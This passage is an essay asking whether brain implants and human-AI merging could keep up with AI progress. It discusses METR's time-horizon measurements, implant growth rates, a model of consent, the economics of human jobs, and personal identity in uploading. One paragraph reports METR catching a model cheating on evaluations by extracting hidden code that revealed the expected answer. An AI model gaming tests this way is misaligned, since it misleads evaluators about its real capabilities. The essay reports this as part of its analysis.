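If coupling works and lasts, people remain part of the system. Strad, a recent graduate writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds some comfort in this, because an AI that developed as part of people might carry their values further into the future than one built separately. But the system might not include many people. Hyperdimensional's 2024 essay *Humanity's Next Leap* describes a future in which everyone directs AI systems equivalent to a company of ten people, then 100, then 1,000. If one person can do the work of 1,000, employers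 may want far fewer people.

If coupling is a detour, it can at most delay machines replacing people. Bostrom's argument implies that an implant good enough to transform someone's thinking would arrive no sooner than machines that could do the thinking alone. Weaker implants might keep some people competitive for a while. This position doesn't imply that machines will replace people, since human-level AI could be a long way off, and people might keep certain jobs for themselves even after it arrives.

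### Which could come first

Coupling can only prevent replacement if it arrives before machines can manage alone. The best-known measure of how quickly machines are getting there comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task it would complete half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the AI takes. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and fits a curve that amounts to

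p = 1 / (1 + (T/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time T, h is the time horizon, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b were 1, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would complete 80 per cent of three-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 48-hour ones.

The horizon has grown faster than METR's staff expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls guessing in January that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, although the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

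*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Those figures are second-hand, but the doubling time is close to the four months that *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives for the original chart.

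Implants have improved much more slowly.

| Measure | Basis | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of text through an implant | 39 characters a minute in 2017, about 336 for Casey Harrell in 2026 | 3 years |
| Neurons that electrodes can record at once | Mineault and colleagues' estimate | 5.2 years |
| Length of task that AI completes half the time | METR's chart | 4 months |

None of these is a measure of intelligence, and the comparison of text speeds is between one person's typing and another's speech. That growth also can't continue for long, since Harrell's speed would match comfortable speech after only about one and a half more doublings.

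Neuralink's VOICE trial of a speech implant runs until October 2028. If METR's horizon kept doubling every four months from a 40-hour week in November 2026, it would reach about 2,150 hours by then, a little over a working year. That pace may not hold, but a similar trial of an implant for enhancement would presumably finish even later.

### What the time horizons leave out

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Most of its tasks involve software, they come with clear instructions, and a computer can score the results. METR also measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person new to the project, who would be much slower than an employee who knew it well.

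Scoring can also matter a great deal. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which it cheated.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the early growth less impressive than it looked on the chart, and the later growth more impressive.

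Results from inside companies are less dramatic. In an update to its September figures, OpenAI estimated that agents in October completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. This suggests a 50 per cent horizon of around three hours, less than a tenth of a working week. Success ranged from 79 per cent at monitoring training runs to 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that popular forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening.

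Even so, OpenAI's agents improved quickly. In March they completed 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks. If OpenAI's estimates are right, the horizon for its own research more than doubled in seven months.

Judgement is the clearest remaining weakness of AI models. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are consistent with the failure of the agents whose papers Kirgis and colleagues sent to the original authors for review. The weakness might be a limit of digital hardware, or it might only reflect how hard it is to train models on tasks whose answers nobody can score quickly.

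### What would have to change

For implants to win this race, someone would first have to show that an implant helps healthy people think better. Surgeons would then have to implant it in very large numbers. Even if the number of users, now a few hundred, doubled every year, it would take about 12 years to reach a million. A device that worked from outside the head, which Merge Labs hopes to build, would avoid much of this delay.

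AI progress would probably also have to slow, and for a decade rather than a few months. That could happen if judgement turned out to limit what AI can do, or if governments held developers back. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive has called for a slower pace. But METR, which spent 11 weeks examining the company's data, saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

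METR also found that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI use, mostly to assist human researchers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

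### A model of people trying to keep up

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, modelled the race mathematically and concluded that implants alone would not be enough. The model contains no data. It gives the human brain a fixed processing capacity, Φ_H, while the capacity of AI grows exponentially:

Φ_AI(t) = Φ_AI(0) × e^(kt)

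Here t is time and k is the rate of growth. People need no help until AI reaches Φ_H. After that they can add a BCI linked to a computer, brain organoids, or both. Either could add unlimited processing capacity, so the BCI's limit has to come from something other than processing capacity.

Kitamura finds the limit in consent. The model assumes that a person's agreement is authentic only if the processing that makes it valid happens in their own brain. A computer can help, but the person has to handle whatever passes between computer and brain, and cannot handle more than Φ_H. Therefore

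I ≤ g(Φ_H, Φ_H)

where I is the amount of consent-related processing the person can manage, and g is a function that rises with the brain's capacity and with the flow of information. The right-hand side is fixed, so a bigger computer doesn't raise it. Once AI passes the level this allows, only extra brain tissue can help, and Kitamura counts a transplanted organoid as part of the brain.

In the model, organoids pose a different risk because larger ones are a greater threat to the person's sense of identity. Kitamura therefore prefers to combine an organoid with a computer, which supplies part of the extra capacity so that the organoid can be smaller.

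The conclusion about implants follows almost directly from the assumptions, because anything that grows exponentially will overtake anything with a fixed limit. The more useful question is how long that takes. If an implant can multiply a person's ability by at most *m*, and AI's ability doubles every *d* years, the implant postpones the moment when AI overtakes the person by

d × log₂(m) years

Suppose AI's ability doubled every year. An implant that doubled a person's ability would delay AI overtaking them by one year. A tenfold increase would delay it by about 3.3 years, and a thousandfold increase by only about ten. niplav makes much the same point in objecting that faster interaction improves a person's position by a constant factor.

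The assumption that consent requires matching the AI's thinking is open to doubt. A patient can validly consent to an operation after hearing the main risks, without knowing everything the surgeon knows. People might likewise consent to an AI's plans by understanding what the plans would do to them. They would then keep a veto but would no longer match the AI's thinking.

Combining an organoid with a BCI does not escape the problem it is meant to solve either. Only the organoid raises the limit on consent, so it would have to keep growing as AI improved, and the risk to identity would grow with it. Nobody yet knows how to integrate both into a human brain. Kitamura also acknowledges leaving out how quickly augmentation technology develops, which matters a great deal if augmentation has to keep pace with AI.

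### Whether the person would stay in the pair

Even if coupling arrived first, competition might later push the person out. Suppose a firm pays an accountant $80,000 a year to work with an AI, and she catches mistakes that would have cost it $120,000. If a better AI leaves only $30,000 worth of mistakes for her to catch, she costs $50,000 more than she saves. A brain implant might help her catch a few more, but it would also cost money.

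Hyperdimensional describes markets as evolutionary processes in which people who merge with AI are likely to outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so". It expresses hope that governments will protect anyone who opts out. But people who merged could be outcompeted too, once an AI did better without a person attached.

The essay also suggests that a close link would let AI use people's tacit knowledge, the know-how they can't put into words. That would be a good reason to keep the accountant as long as only she had that knowledge, but an AI that had followed her judgements for ten years might learn to make them itself.

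The firm would then keep her only if employing her were worth $50,000 a year for some reason other than her performance. The law could provide such a reason by requiring a qualified person to approve every set of accounts and fining firms that ignored the rule. This would save her job, though she might end up signing whatever the AI produced. Firms could also move the work to a country without the rule.

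Customers might prefer a person to a machine. Chess engines beat every human player, yet people still follow human championships. This preference can be strong where the person is part of what customers are paying for, as with a musician or a priest, but few people feel it about tax preparation.

In politics, people may insist on human decisions because of who has the right to make them. Even if an AI could predict everyone's vote almost perfectly, most voters would still want an election. A more accurate AI would not weaken this reason, because voters' authority doesn't come from accuracy.

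Through ownership, people could keep control of machines and live off their output without doing any of the work, as long as courts kept upholding their property rights. A shareholder in the accountant's firm would still receive dividends after machines had taken every job there. The accountant would benefit only if she owned shares.

None of these protections requires an implant. They could keep people in charge of machines that work alone, so they are at least as useful to people who think coupling is a needlessly indirect route to human-level AI as to those who favor it.

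### Whether the person would survive

The philosopher Susan Schneider worries that merging with AI could end the life of the person it was meant to save. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*, describes two ways this might happen. If microchips cannot be conscious, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness would leave something that behaved like the person but felt nothing. Even if chips can be conscious, too many changes might turn the person into someone else.

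Whether that second danger is real depends on what a person is.

| Theory | What a person essentially is | What it implies for merging |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | Memories and overall mental make-up | A person could move to silicon if these carried over |
| Brain-based materialism | A particular living brain and body | Replacing the brain ends the person |
| No-self view | Nothing, because the self is an illusion | There is no self to lose |

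Schneider says that Kurzweil, Bostrom and many other supporters of radical enhancement hold a version of the first theory, which she calls patternism. On this view, a person is the pattern of computation in the brain and can survive in any material that carries the same pattern.

Schneider tests the idea that having the right pattern is enough to make someone the same person, using Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up in the new body, but finds himself still in the scanner, as ill as before. He and the android have the same pattern, but they can't both be Jake. Schneider concludes that having the right pattern is not enough. She suggests that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time, as the man in the scanner does and the android does not. If so,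 uploading would create a replacement for Jake but would not save him.

This argument is strong against copying a mind but weaker against implants, which leave the brain in place and produce no second Jake. Futurism's *Scientist* reports that Schneider still extended her warning to Neuralink, writing in the Financial Times that people could add chips to their brains but "there will be a point at which you end your life".

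Supporters of merging can reply that a gradual change has no such point. If surgeons replaced a woman's brain cell by cell, it is hard to believe that losing any one cell would kill her. If she survives each replacement, she seems to survive all 86 billion. Her brain also follows one continuous path, so she meets the condition that Jake's android fails. Kurzweil adds that even long-lived neurons constantly replace their molecules, so people already survive the gradual replacement of their parts.

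The reply is appealing but not conclusive. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but removing enough grains eventually leaves no heap at all. The woman might likewise gradually cease to exist without any particular cell making the difference. A materialist could also object that neurons replace their molecules with more of the same kind, whereas the surgeons use something else. If the surgeons kept her old cells and reassembled them, two people would have a claim to be her.

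Someone unsure which theory is right has a reason to stop at a modest implant. But if Chalmers is right, keeping up with machines will probably mean giving up the biological brain entirely, so a modest implant won't be enough.

### Merging as a form of replacement

Critics of Sam Altman argue that the merge he favours would itself replace humanity. In May 2026, Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, compares this with Altman's earlier remarks. In 2016, Altman told The New Yorker that the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge was uploading brains to the cloud, and that he would love it. He has also signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain uploaded when he dies.

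The philosopher Torres distinguishes technologies that improve human life from those that would turn people into something else. Uploaded minds would have no bodies, would not age and could share memories directly, so Torres considers them a new species. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that Altman's plan for avoiding human extinction is for humanity to go extinct.

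The charge fits uploading much better than everything Altman calls a merge. His 2017 essay also counted close friendship with a chatbot, which wouldn't turn anyone into a new species. Merge Labs' proposed devices would let people keep their bodies. Torres counts students who leave their essays to AI as an early stage of merging, but a student who has stopped thinking critically is still human and can start again.

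Whether uploading would be a catastrophe depends largely on whether the people who upload survive. If an uploaded person is the same person as the original, humanity could disappear as a biological species without anyone dying. If Schneider is right, everyone who uploaded by having their brain destroyed and copied would die, and their copies would replace them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) raises another possibility from science fiction, in which minds merge until only a few individuals remain.

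Torres also expects billionaires to keep any merge for themselves. That is a guess about their motives, and it fits poorly with companies' efforts to sell AI to as many people as possible, though brain surgery is harder to sell cheaply than a chatbot. If implants did make people much more capable, those who could afford them might replace those who couldn't, well before machines replaced anyone who had an implant.

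People who could afford an implant would depend on the firm that made it. An accountant who needed her implant to keep her job would be vulnerable if the firm raised the subscription price, changed how the AI advised her or went out of business. She could switch chatbots in an afternoon, but switching implants might require another operation.
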